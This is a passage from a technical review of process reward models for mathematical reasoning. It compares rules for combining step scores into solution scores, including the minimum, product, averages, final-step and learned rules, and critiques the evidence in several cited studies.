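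That margin is doubtful because two of the columns behind it look miscopied. The seven AUCs printed for the minimum exactly match the paper's figures, in another table, for detecting individual wrong steps. The seven printed for the arithmetic mean match the solution-level figures for a different validity score, one that leaves out the neutral probability, so there is no usable figure for the arithmetic mean. The paper's main results include solution-level AUCs for the minimum, and the geometric mean is much closer to these. The minimum leads for six of the seven versions, by between 0.5 and 6.0 points, and trails by 0.4 for the other, an average lead of 2.4 points. With 159 solutions, the standard error of a single AUC near 85% is about three points, so this is modest support for the minimum over the geometric mean.

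The redundancy test set had 300 solutions, half of them with redundant steps. Both averages beat the maximum for all seven versions, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, though no rule had an AUC above 66.6%. The labels recorded only whether a solution had redundant steps, so the maximum would have classified every solution correctly if the step scores had been perfect. Xia and colleagues suggest that their redundancy scores were noisy and that averaging reduced the noise. They kept the maximum anyway, partly because they expected better models to make the scores more accurate.

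Zhang, Gao and colleagues compared rules for best-of-N. Their PRM, BiPRM, scores each step twice, once after reading the steps before it and once after reading the later steps in reverse order. A small network sets the weights of the two scores. A later check can therefore raise the score of an earlier step, which can't happen with an ordinary PRM. They trained nine versions of it on Math-Shepherd data and tested each on two benchmarks with candidates from three generators, for a total of 54 configurations. Accuracy, averaged over all configurations and over values of N from 8 to 128, was as follows.

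| Rule | Average best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 47.45% |
| Minimum | 47.34% |
| Product | 47.01% |
| Maximum | 45.88% |

The mean beats the minimum by 0.11 points, and the paper gives no error bars. Across nine combinations of generator and underlying model, the mean comes first in five, the minimum in three and the maximum in one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues kept the minimum because earlier work had used it and because a single error invalidates a proof. When the gap is this small, it is reasonable to choose on principle. But BiPRM was trained on Math-Shepherd's success labels, so the principle about proofs doesn't directly apply to its scores.

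Surprisingly, the maximum loses less than two points even though it ignores every step except the best one. This is likely because BiPRM's backward pass takes the end of the solution into account when scoring even the first step, so any one score already reflects much of the rest. The candidates also seem to have averaged only about three steps, which leaves the rules little room to differ and means the experiment hardly tests the effect of length.

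The widest set of counting rules appears in *Grounding the Score*, a 2026 study of problems with images. Its method asks the generator to declare which visual facts each step relies on, and checks these claims against facts that a separate model has extracted from the image. If the claims look unreliable, the method pulls the scores of the steps that depend on the image towards neutral. The study then compared five rules for choosing among eight candidates from generators of three sizes. Besides the geometric mean, the share of steps passed and the first-error position, it tried two others:

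- The streak score adds the length of the current run of passing steps at each passing step and subtracts 1 at each failing step, then rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. An error in the middle of a solution costs the most because it breaks up the longest run. Before rescaling, a ten-step solution scores 55 without errors, 44 with one error at either end and 24 with one at step 5.
- The position-weighted mean gives step t a weight of t, so the last of ten steps counts ten times as much as the first.

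| Rule | 8B generator | 26B generator | 38B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (one sample) | 32.8% | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| Geometric mean | 41.7% | 46.8% | 55.2% |
| First-error position | 41.3% | 46.3% | 54.7% |
| Share of steps passed | 41.0% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| Streak score | 40.7% | 45.4% | 54.0% |
| Position-weighted mean | 39.5% | 44.0% | 52.5% |

The geometric mean came first on all five benchmarks with all three generators. But it beat the first-error position by at most 0.6 points, and the study didn't test the minimum, the product or the plain arithmetic mean. Every rule tested beat a single sample by at least 6.7 points, so most of the gain didn't depend on the choice of rule.

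The study uses the geometric mean so that its adjustment for unreliable images can affect the ranking. The adjustment moves a step's score towards neutral but never across the pass mark, so it doesn't change the share of steps passed, the streak score or the first-error position. The first-error position came within half a point of the geometric mean overall, so the adjustment may have contributed little to selection. The position-weighted mean probably did worst because misread images tend to cause errors early in a solution, where this rule gives steps little weight. The study instead attributes the poor result to excessive penalties for single minor errors.

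### The argument that errors compound

Lee and colleagues make the most direct case that length undermines PRMs. They compared PRMs with ORMs on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. They built each type in a discriminative form, which outputs a score directly, and a generative form, which writes an assessment before giving a verdict. The discriminative PRM used the lowest step score as the solution's score. The generative PRM was instructed to judge the steps in order, stop at the first one it found wrong and reject the solution. This is an all-or-nothing rule, although no formula combines step scores.

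They first trained all four models on the human labels of PRM800K and tested them on mathematics. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as Lightman and colleagues had found in 2023, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. On the 14 subjects, with step labels written by a language model, the generative ORM was the best overall, the discriminative PRM and ORM were about equal, and the generative PRM was well behind. The order was the same for candidates from four other generators.

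Lee and colleagues attribute the change partly to solution length. The more steps a solution has, the more likely a PRM is to misjudge at least one and reject the solution, as in the calculation with 2% false alarms. They also prove bounds on the error of each model's log score. An ORM's expected squared error stays below a constant, regardless of the number of steps T. The discriminative PRM's expected squared error is at least (σ² − 2γ)T, where σ² and γ are constants from the assumptions. This bound grows in proportion to T when σ² exceeds 2γ.

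The contrast between the bounds is weaker evidence than it looks. The ORM's constant bound assumes that the variance of its error doesn't grow with T. This may be false, since an ORM could well become less accurate when it has to read a longer text. A product of step scores would give linear growth, because its log is a sum of T terms and independent errors in the terms add up. The discriminative PRM in the experiments used the minimum, which depends on a single step's score, so its log error needn't grow linearly. A growing error also doesn't imply worse selection if it affects all the candidates for a problem alike.

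The measurements are mixed as well. Lee and colleagues grouped solutions by number of steps and found that, as solutions got longer, both PRMs lost accuracy at judging the final answer much faster than the ORMs did. For best-of-N, they correlated each subject's improvement over majority vote with the average number of steps in its solutions. The correlation was −0.608 for the generative PRM, −0.058 for the discriminative PRM, 0.316 for the discriminative ORM and 0.399 for the generative ORM. With 14 subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and only the generative PRM's does. The correlation is practically zero for the discriminative PRM, the only one of the four models that combines step scores by a formula.

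The study offers another explanation for the generative PRM's trouble with length. For its training data, the team kept only written assessments whose step verdicts agreed with the step labels. Long solutions have more verdicts that can disagree, so this filter removed many of them. A model trained on few long solutions could judge them badly under any rule for combining step scores. The filter left 94,156 assessments for the generative PRM, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM, and their lengths no longer resembled those of the test solutions. The generative PRM improved least in the subjects with the largest length mismatch, with a correlation of −0.625.

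### Solutions that correct themselves

A solution can also contain a wrong step that the generator later corrects. Language models trained to reason at length often do this, and their longer solutions give them more opportunities. Lee and colleagues tested the four models on such cases, using the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that have at least one wrong step but a right final answer. The PRMs did particularly badly on them. Moving from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because the larger PRMs had learned more thoroughly to treat everything after an error as wrong.

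To check that the ORMs weren't just recognizing right answers, the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' accuracy dropped sharply, so they do use the reasoning. But the test is scored on whether the final answer is right, so a PRM that correctly finds the wrong step and rejects the solution fails. The selection criterion also admits solutions in which the error was never repaired and the right answer came by luck. The result is clearer evidence of a mismatch between step correctness and final answers than of a failure to recognize repairs.

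None of the rules in this section can by itself distinguish a repaired error from an unrepaired one. Suppose a six-step solution scores 0.95 on every step except step 3, which scores 0.10, and step 4 withdraws step 3. The minimum is 0.10 and the product is 0.08, so both rules rate the solution as wrong. The arithmetic mean is 0.81, but it would be the same if step 4 had built on the error and received the same score. The PRM has to make the distinction by scoring later steps low when they rely on the mistake and high when they don't. A PRM can't learn to do this from training labels that stop at the first error.

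### Would better labels or a correction for length help?

The labels may be at fault, rather than PRMs themselves. Lee and colleagues' evidence gives this some support. When they randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM's accuracy at judging final answers fell steeply, while the generative PRM's fell less. The PRM that beat its ORM counterpart used human labels, and the one that only matched its counterpart used labels from a language model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the 14-subject problems also tend to have longer solutions.

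Better labels would shift the effect of length to longer solutions without removing it. If they cut the PRM's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2%, taking the minimum would reject only 6% of sound 30-step solutions, but it would still reject 45% of sound 300-step solutions. With a tenfold lower false-alarm rate, solutions can be about ten times as long before the same share of sound ones is rejected.

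The other reply is to correct the rule for length, for instance by replacing the product with the geometric mean. This removes the automatic penalty for additional steps, but it doesn't make a single error easier to detect, because taking the root doesn't change the ranking of solutions of the same length. Suppose each step's log score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Lowering one score from 0.95 to 0.05 lowers the sum of the logs by 2.94. That is 3.1 times the standard deviation of the total noise over 10 steps, 1.8 times over 30 and about equal to it over 100. Dividing the sum by the number of steps doesn't change these ratios, because it shrinks the error's effect and the noise by the same factor.

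The minimum needs a different correction. A researcher could record the usual minimum for sound solutions of each length, then judge a new solution's minimum against those of sound solutions with the same number of steps. A 30-step solution with a minimum of 0.6 might then rank above a 5-step solution with a minimum of 0.7. Testing this correction, or the geometric mean, on Lee and colleagues' candidates with the PRM held fixed would show how much of the discriminative PRM's decline with length comes from the rule for combining step scores.

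## The final step's score and scorers that predict success

The final-step rule uses the last step's score as the solution score and discards the others. Unlike the product of the step scores, this score doesn't automatically fall as steps are added. The rule is the right choice for a PRM that predicts success perfectly, but an odd one for a PRM trained to judge whether each step is correct, since an error in step 3 makes a proof wrong even if step 9 is sound.

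### The chance of a right answer from here

For a solution of k steps, let V(t) be the probability that the generator ends with the right answer, given the problem and the first t steps:

V(t) = P(right final answer | problem, steps 1 to t).

This is the success target. In reinforcement learning, V is called a value function. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines step quality this way and treats V(t) as a hidden quantity that researchers can only estimate from a limited number of completions.

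Before the first step, V(0) is the generator's solve rate on the problem. After the last step, nothing remains to be generated, so the true V(k) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A PRM doesn't have the answer key, so its last score estimates how likely the written answer is to be right.

V(t) also depends on the generator, because the same step may leave a strong model with a 90% chance of success and a weak one with 20%. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a PRM on completions by a version of Google's PaLM 2, then used it to score solutions from a model fine-tuned to revise its own attempts. An ORM trained on the revising model's solutions did better than the PRM, and the team attributed this to the change of generator.

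### Why the last value is enough

Suppose V(2) is 0.6. The generator then writes one of two next steps with equal probability: a substitution that raises the chance of success to 0.9, or a clumsy expansion that lowers it to 0.3. The average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.6, and this is no coincidence. The chance of success after step 2 is the average over everything that can follow, weighted by how likely it is:

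V(t) = E[V(t+1) | problem, steps 1 to t].

A sequence with this property is a martingale. Its next value may be higher or lower, but the expected change is always zero.

Each of the values V(1), …, V(k−1) depends on only part of the solution, while V(k) depends on all of it. Once V(k) is known, the earlier values don't help predict whether the answer is right. A solution whose values climbed from 0.2 to 0.9 is as likely to be right as one whose values stayed at 0.9.

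A PRM works as an ORM when only its final step's score is used. Every completion from the last step has the same answer, so that step's Monte Carlo label is whether the answer is right, which is also the ORM's label. The two are also similar at earlier positions. If an ORM predicts the outcome at every token, its best possible prediction is the chance of success from that token, which is what the PRM's Monte Carlo labels estimate. The main difference is the noise in the labels. Where the true chance is 0.5, the ORM's single-outcome label has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a PRM label based on the fraction of successes among 16 completions has a standard deviation of 0.125.

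There is also a correct way to multiply success scores, which is to multiply their ratios:

V(k) = V(0) × V(1)/V(0) × V(2)/V(1) × … × V(k)/V(k−1).

Everything on the right cancels except V(k). All candidates for a problem share V(0), so ranking them by the product of the ratios is the same as ranking them by the final value. A step that makes success more likely has a ratio above 1 and so raises the product, whereas adding a step can never raise a product of probabilities. Feng and colleagues use the square root of the ratio during generation to decide which partial solutions to continue. *GenPRM* (2025) derives its step labels from the ratio because many steps with some successful completions are still wrong.

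### What the minimum and the product do to success scores

Suppose a PRM gives one solution the success scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and another 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6.

| Step scores | Final step | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | **0.9** | 0.5 | **0.315** |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.216 |

If the scores are accurate, the first solution is right with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. The minimum ranks the second higher because the first started with a lower score, even though the first solution's later steps removed most of the doubt. The product ranks the two correctly here, but its values, 0.315 and 0.216, are not the probabilities of anything useful.

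The product fails more clearly when routine steps come before the hard part. Suppose the generator solves a problem 30% of the time. The first three steps of a long solution restate the question, name the variables and write down an equation, none of which changes the chance of success. The fourth step finds the substitution needed to solve the problem. The scores are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95. A short solution never finds the substitution and scores 0.3 and 0.4. The product is 0.023 for the long solution and 0.12 for the short one, so using the product selects the worse candidate. The product counts the initial uncertainty about finding the substitution three times, even though step 4 resolved it.

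Zhang and colleagues object to multiplying Monte Carlo estimates on these grounds, since the estimates for different steps depend on each other.

Success scores for early steps mostly reflect how hard the problem is. *MM-PRM* (2025), which trains a PRM for mathematics problems with images, notes that a logically sound step can have a low Monte Carlo score because the problem is ambiguous or visually complex. This difficulty is the same for every candidate solution, so it can't help choose between them. But on a hard problem, a good solution's lowest score usually comes near the beginning, so the minimum ranks good solutions by small differences between their opening lines.

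The martingale property limits how misleading a low minimum can be. Let v be the solve rate and a a threshold below it, and let h be the probability that the success score ever falls to a or lower. At most a fraction a of those solutions recover, so v can't exceed ha + (1 − h), and h can't exceed (1 − v)/(1 − a). The share of right solutions whose score ever fell to a or lower is therefore at most

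a(1 − v) / (v(1 − a)).

With a threshold of 0.1, this limit is 11% for a problem the generator solves half the time and 44% for one it solves 20% of the time. A low minimum is good evidence against a solution to an easy problem, but it can be much weaker evidence on a hard one, even with perfect success scores.

### When the rules agree

The product, the minimum and the final step's score are equal if the labels are perfect and a step counts as correct whenever at least one possible continuation from it reaches the right answer. If such a continuation exists after step 5, one also exists after step 4, namely step 5 followed by the same continuation. The labels can therefore change from 1 to 0 along a solution, as in 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, but never from 0 back to 1. All three scores are then 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

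Feng and colleagues use this definition for human step labels, which is why they find the product and the minimum unbiased for those labels. They show that both rules are biased for success scores, even if every score is exact. A correct solution has a final value of 1, but its product and minimum are below 1 if success was uncertain at any step.

The definition only loosely describes human judgment. A generator that can detect a mistake and start again can reach the right answer from almost any unfinished solution. Nearly every step before the answer would then count as correct by this definition, and only the last label would separate right solutions from wrong ones.

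With real Monte Carlo labels, the rules give different results, partly because the number of completions is small. Suppose the chance of success is 0.1 after one step and 0.3 after the next. With eight completions each, the first step gets a hard label of 0 with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the second gets a 1 with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The labels therefore rise from 0 to 1 about 41% of the time, which perfect labels never do. *Athena* (2025) points out that hard labels depend on the number of samples, the problem's difficulty and the ability of the model that writes the completions. It keeps only the steps that get the same label when different models write the completions.

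Hard labels also change what the PRM learns. If an unfinished solution's chance of success is V, a PRM that fits these labels perfectly gives it the score 1 − (1 − V)⁸, so 0.1 becomes 0.57, 0.3 becomes 0.94 and 0.5 becomes 0.996. The last step's score doesn't change, because all completions from it have the same answer. In the example with the substitution, the long solution would have scores of about 0.94, 0.94, 0.94, 1.00 and 0.95, and the short one 0.94 and 0.40.

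| Product of scores | Long solution | Short solution |
|---|---|---|
| Exact success scores | 0.023 | **0.120** |
| Hard-label scores, 8 completions | **0.795** | 0.377 |

With hard labels, the early scores no longer reflect most of the problem's difficulty, so the product now selects the better solution. The minimum, which had tied at 0.3, now selects it too. So in theory, the choice of rule should matter most for PRMs trained on soft labels.

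This distortion may also partly explain why leading PRMs often overestimate the chance of eventual success, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports. Overestimation doesn't affect best-of-N under the final-step rule if it preserves the order of the scores, but it does affect systems that use the scores to decide how many candidates to sample for each problem.

### Final scores after an early error

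The final-step rule has a different problem when human labeling stops at the first error. Later steps get no labels, so the scorer isn't trained to score the final step of a solution that went wrong earlier, yet the rule judges the solution by that score.

If a solution goes wrong at step 3 of 5, a PRM trained on such labels might score its steps 0.97, 0.95, 0.10, 0.93 and 0.95. The last step may well follow from the one before it, so 0.95 can be a reasonable conditional score. The minimum (0.10) and the product (0.08) are both low, but the final-step rule ranks this solution above a sound one whose last step scores 0.92.

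A PRM can learn a useful final score if its training data includes the steps after an error. Monte Carlo labels can cover these steps because a program can complete a solution from any point. Uesato and colleagues marked every step after the first mistake as wrong, which also gives the last step of a flawed solution a low target.

### The comparisons of 2024

Snell and colleagues compared the final-step rule with the product and the minimum on MATH problems. They first trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K, but it often gave high scores to bad solutions, a flaw that even best-of-N could exploit. The annotators had labeled solutions from GPT-4, and Snell and colleagues suspected that these differed too much from PaLM 2's. They therefore sampled 16 solutions per training problem from their own PaLM 2 generator, ran 16 completions from every step and trained a PRM on the resulting soft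 labels.

The final-step rule did best. The team wrote that earlier work had found the minimum best, and suggested that its own result differed because of the soft labels. The claim about earlier work is overstated, since the minimum and the product nearly tied in the four-way test of 2023.

The PRM also beat an ORM built on the same language model, by a margin that grew with the number of candidates. This is surprising because the PRM works as an ORM at test time under the final-step rule. Snell and colleagues suggested that training on steps may help mainly through representation learning. The model would develop better internal features for judging mathematics, which would improve its last score even though the earlier scores aren't used to select a solution. They left the idea to future work.

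Also in 2024, Sun, Yu and colleagues, in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, compared a wider set of rules on three kinds of scorer. One was a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels and another was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels. They built the third, an "outcome and process reward model", by mixing the human step labels with outcome labels for whole solutions. Besides the final step, product, minimum, maximum and arithmetic mean, they tried two rules based on the odds p/(1 − p):

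- The mean-logit rule averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability.
- The mean-odds rule averages the odds themselves.

The mean-odds rule behaves much like the maximum, because odds grow very fast as a score approaches 1. Scores of 0.99 and 0.50 have odds of 99 and 1, which average 50, while two scores of 0.95 have average odds of 19. The mean-logit rule ranks these pairs the other way, giving 0.91 for the first and 0.95 for the second.

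The final-step rule did poorly on the human-labelled PRM and much better on the other two scorers. It improved when the team added outcome labels, which give the last step of every solution a training target, even if the solution has an early error. This supports the explanation about missing training targets. The minimum generally worked well for best-of-N on all three scorers, so the study doesn't show that the final step is always the best rule for success scores.

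A separate test measured how often each scorer classified steps and final outcomes correctly. The step test used part of PRM800K's test data, and the outcome test used solutions from the team's generator. Right and wrong cases were equally common in both, so guessing would score 50%.

| Scorer | Steps | Final outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled PRM | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| ORM | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Combined scorer | 79.8% | 74.4% |

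The table labels both of the first two scorers ORMs, but the accompanying text shows that the one with high step accuracy is the PRM. The PRM scores steps well but outcomes badly, so it is unsuited to a rule that uses the final step's score as the score for the whole solution.

Feng and colleagues' results later that year fit this pattern. The final step's score did best with their Math-Shepherd scorer but not with their PRM800K scorer. A value function they trained themselves behaved like the Math-Shepherd scorer. They suggested that, with the PRM800K scorer, the product and the minimum benefit from pooling several scores, as an ensemble of models does.

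### Soft labels or the success target?

Testing the final-step rule on a PRM trained on hard Monte Carlo labels could help separate Snell and colleagues' explanation from the martingale argument. If the rule's advantage comes from soft labels, as Snell and colleagues suggest, it should disappear on that PRM. If it comes from the success target, as the martingale argument implies, some of it should remain.

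Feng and colleagues found that the final step's score worked best for the PRM they trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels, which are hard, so soft labels are not necessary for this result. Zhang and colleagues later found the final step's score clearly better than the product and the minimum for several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but found the opposite for human and model-judged labels. What the labels measure seems to matter more than whether they are soft or hard.

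It is harder to tell whether soft labels increase the advantage, as the calculation with eight completions suggests, because the two kinds of label also differ in how well they train a PRM. Zhang and colleagues got better results from hard labels after filtering their data, while *MM-PRM* got better results from soft labels under all six of the rules it tested for combining scores. Those rules didn't include the final-step rule, but they did include the sum of the scores' logarithms, which ranks solutions exactly as the product does. If the only effect of soft labels were to put more of the problem's difficulty into the early scores, they should have done worse under the product. But they also preserve differences that a hard label erases, such as that between one success in eight and seven in eight, and this may have outweighed the harm.

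Practice since 2024 has followed the theory only loosely. *SCAN* (2025) trains its PRM on partly denoised Monte Carlo labels but uses the minimum step score in its main experiments. *SPARE* (2025) uses the final step's score and cites recent findings that support this choice. But its labels come from a model that evaluates each step using a reference solution, so the martingale argument doesn't directly apply to them.

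### Relying on a single score

The martingale argument assumes perfect predictions, but a real PRM's scores are noisy. The final-step rule uses only one score, so it can't reduce the noise by averaging. If the last line only repeats an answer derived in the line before, V(k−1) and V(k) are equal, and averaging the two scores would halve the variance of the noise, provided their errors are independent. Earlier scores are less useful because V may have changed a great deal after those steps.

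Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured how far ordinary reward models are from this ideal. These models learn from pairs of responses to general requests, where people or a language model chose the better response, and training uses only the score at the last token. Given only the first half of each response, the seven models tested picked the better one 48% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing. Nikulkov then added two training penalties, one for differences between each token's score and the final score, and one for differences between neighboring tokens' scores. In theory, each penalty pushes the scores towards a martingale. Accuracy from the first half rose to between 58% and 89%, but the scores were still only approximately a martingale.

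A single score can also be exploited. Snell and colleagues used their PRM to guide a search that repeatedly extends the most promising partial solutions. This beat best-of-N with a small budget but often did worse with a large one. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long.

The final-step rule is more robust than the product when a solution is missing a step. Zheng took one candidate from each pool of 32, deleted a step without changing the answer, rescored this copy with the PRM and substituted it for another candidate. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1 from the product, so the copy's product score often rises automatically. Its final-step score rises only if the PRM scores the last line higher than before. Across seven scorers and two benchmarks, the product switched to the incomplete copy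 12.3 percentage points more often than the final-step rule did (95% interval 11.0 to 13.6). This analysis excluded problems where the copy had replaced the candidate that either rule originally selected.

The final-step rule still does not test the reasoning, because a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty argument can get a high success score.

### Does training on steps improve the final score?

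The table of classification accuracies gives some support to Snell and colleagues' idea about representations. The combined scorer classified final outcomes with 74.4% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for the ORM. It was trained on step labels as well as outcome labels, and the step labels may have improved its judgment of whole solutions. But it also had more training data, and the gap is small.

Nikulkov's experiment tests more directly whether training at intermediate positions is enough. The two penalties greatly improved the scores in the middle of a response, but they changed the accuracy of the final score by only −0.6 to +0.4 points across the seven models. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, the larger models did improve, especially on questions about safety and on whether a response stays on topic. However, the intermediate targets came from the model's own final scores, so they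 contained no new information about the responses, whereas Snell and colleagues' PRM learned from 16 fresh completions at every step.

The PRM may have done better because those completions gave it more and better training data, not because of representations. The labels for a ten-step solution with 16 completions per step draw on 160 checked answers, while an ORM's training data has one for the same solution. The PRM's labels for unfinished solutions are also less noisy.

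Other comparisons of PRMs with ORMs don't settle the question, because they used different rules for combining step scores. In Feng and colleagues' main experiment, the Math-Shepherd PRM used the minimum in a weighted vote. It beat the ORM in three of four combinations of generator and benchmark, by 0.5 to 2.9 points, and lost by 2.4 points in the other. Lee and colleagues' discriminative PRM, which only matched its ORM counterpart on 14 subjects, also used the minimum. *ToolComp* (2025) reports that a PRM did much better than an ORM at choosing between attempts at tasks that require software tools (42.65% against 23.89%), but the PRM's best rule was the maximum.

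There is better evidence for the opposite influence, that of outcome training on judgments about steps. Uesato and colleagues found that an ORM agreed more closely with a PRM's judgments than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Sun and colleagues found the same on two sets of solutions to MATH problems. Recognizing sound steps may be easier for a model than working out the answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this effect. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model to judge whole solutions, rewards it only for outcomes, and reports that a strong PRM emerges as a by-product.

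The effect has limits. A version of Nikulkov's model trained on mathematics with only outcome labels averaged an F1 score of 44.9 on ProcessBench, while a much larger PRM trained on step labels reached 78.3.

Researchers could separate the two explanations for Snell and colleagues' result by training an ORM on as many checked completions as the PRM, treating each completion as a full solution with its own outcome label. If selecting by the PRM's last score still gave better answers, its lead could not be due to extra data.

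## Learned rules and scorers trained through the rule

The product, the minimum, the averages and the final-step rule are formulas that researchers choose in advance. Data can also shape the solution score, in two ways. Researchers can keep a finished step scorer and fit a small model that uses its output to predict whether the solution is right. Or they can fix a formula and train the scorer through it, so that an error in the solution score changes the step scores.

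### Fitting a rule to finished step scores

Logistic regression is the simplest fitted rule. For each solution, a researcher computes a few features x₁, …, x_m, such as the sum of the log scores, the log of the lowest score, the last score and the number of steps. The predicted probability q of a right answer is given by

log(q / (1 − q)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_m x_m,

and training chooses the weights b by the same objective as an ORM's. Several fixed rules are special cases. With a positive weight on the sum of the logs and zero elsewhere, the model ranks solutions as the product does. With all the weight on the log of the lowest score, it ranks them as the minimum does.

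Learning the rule requires no step labels, only solutions with checked answers. A rule with a handful of weights can be fitted to relatively few solutions, but they should come from many problems, because candidates for the same problem share its difficulty. With more data, the rule can have separate weights for early, middle and late steps, which lets it learn how much an error matters at each position. A small neural network could take the whole list of scores as input.

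A fitted rule can also learn a length effect that is useless for selection. Suppose half the training problems are easy, with solutions of about 5 steps that are right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with solutions of about 20 steps that are right 30% of the time. Suppose also that length is unrelated to correctness among solutions to the same problem. A regression on all the solutions still gives the number of steps a negative weight, because long solutions mostly belong to hard problems. In best-of-N, all the candidates answer the same problem, so the rule favors shorter ones even though they are no more likely to be right.

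Training on comparisons within each problem avoids this. If s_i is the fitted score of candidate i, the loss for a right candidate r is −log(exp(s_r) / Σ exp(s_i)), where the sum covers r and the wrong candidates for that problem. Anything these candidates share, including the problem's difficulty, cancels.

The other danger is fitting the habits of one generator. Extra checks may accompany errors in one generator's solutions and careful, correct work in another's, so the right weight on length would be negative for the first and positive for the second. Snell and colleagues found that step scores can also become less reliable when the generator changes. A fair test therefore needs new generators as well as new problems.

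### Two systems with a learned part and a fixed average

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores steps from the generator's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token. The generator, Qwen3-8B, stays frozen. A smaller trained model with 0.6 billion parameters receives the hidden state at the end of each step and outputs three probabilities for that step: right, wrong and a "buffer" for unclear cases. The probability of "right" is the step score. A fixed rule, the arithmetic mean, combines the step scores into the solution score.

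The training labels come only from final answers. Every step of a solution with a right answer gets the label y = 1, and every step of the others gets y = 0. For a solution of T steps, the loss is

−(1/T) Σ [y log(p_right + p_buffer) + (1 − y) log(p_wrong + p_buffer)].

The buffer lets the model avoid a definite judgment on a good step in a failed solution. But the loss is also zero if the model puts every step in the buffer. The buffer still helped in practice, since a version with two classes and the standard loss did worse.

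TrajSelector gives every step the final outcome as its target, as Cobbe and colleagues did when they trained their ORM, so it is close to an ORM whose predictions are averaged over the steps. With ideal predictions, the average would be worse than the last prediction alone, but averaging may help when predictions are noisy. The ablations in the TrajSelector paper's main text change the loss, the generator and the scorer's starting model, but they don't test alternatives to the mean.

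Yu and colleagues trained the scorer on about 134,000 solutions, half of them correct, and tested it on six sets of competition problems. With 32 candidates per problem, it solved 137 of 260, compared with 124 for majority vote, 127 for the best of the 7-billion-parameter PRMs and 119 for a Qwen PRM of that size. The scorer had the advantage of being trained on solutions from the generator used in the test. It also depends on that generator's hidden states, so a different generator would normally need a newly trained scorer.

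*SEEKJUDGE* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits a small model to finished scores, but these scores rate a whole attempt rather than its individual steps. It judges computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing in ordinary software. A language model reads a record of the attempt and gives it seven scores from 0 to 100, for qualities such as progress towards the goal, redundancy and the strength of the evidence for success. A gradient-boosted regressor, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then combines the seven scores into one.

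The model also puts each step into one of nine classes, and a rubric written by people gives each class a score. When the system supplies rewards for training an agent, the total for an attempt with N steps is

R = S_attempt + (2/N) × (sum of the step scores),

where S_attempt is the regressor's output. The weights of the seven overall scores are therefore learned, while the step scores enter through a fixed mean.

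Across six settings, agents trained with this reward succeeded on 3.3 percentage points more test tasks than agents trained with the benchmark's own rule-based checks (standard error 1.15 points). This comparison tests the whole system, including the components that read the screenshots, so it gives little evidence about the regressor. Wan and colleagues fit the regressor separately for offline judging and for training agents. In one setting they also trained an agent with the offline fit, and it still did better than the agent trained with the rule-based reward, which suggests that the fit transfers to some extent.

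### Training through the product

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) is the hazard-based method that Zhang and colleagues present in *Linking Process to Outcome*. Its solution score is S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(T)), where the hazard h(t) is the probability that step t puts the right answer out of reach if no earlier step has. Training uses three losses:

- For a solution with a right answer, the loss is −log S(T).
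- For a solution with a wrong answer, one loss is −log(1 − S(T)), which lowers the predicted chance of success.
- If the first wrong state in that solution is at step z, another loss is −log[h(z) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(z−1))], which teaches the scorer where the failure occurred.

Suppose a four-step solution has hazards of 0.02, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.10. Then S(4) is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.335. If the answer is right, the loss is 1.09. If it is wrong and step 3 was the first wrong state, the two losses are 0.41 and 0.58, and both raise h(3) in training.

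This approach differs less from PRMs that treat steps in isolation than Zhang and colleagues suggest. The first and third losses together are the ordinary PRM objective with labels that stop at the first error, which is close to how Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM. Only the −log(1 − S(T)) term is new, and it also gives the scorer a training signal for steps after the first error, where such labels provide none.

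The team trained CRM and its baselines on Math-Shepherd data and used them to select among solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. PQM, one of the baselines, is a PRM that learns to rank steps instead of classifying them. The table averages the reported best-of-N accuracies over N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Each column heading gives the benchmark and the language model the scorers are built on. GSM-Plus is a harder variant of GSM8K.

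| Scorer and rule | MATH, Qwen 3B | MATH, Llama 8B | GSM-Plus, Qwen 3B | GSM-Plus, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 50.6% | 45.8% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| PRM, minimum | 54.7% | 48.5% | 67.4% | 68.5% |
| PQM, minimum | 54.6% | 49.7% | **68.5%** | 66.7% |
| CRM, product | **55.7%** | **50.2%** | 68.3% | **68.6%** |

CRM comes first in three of the four columns, but by at most one point. The comparison also changes both the rule and the training. A PRM trained on labels that stop at the first error and scored by the product would show what the extra loss contributes, but the paper's ablations vary only the third loss.

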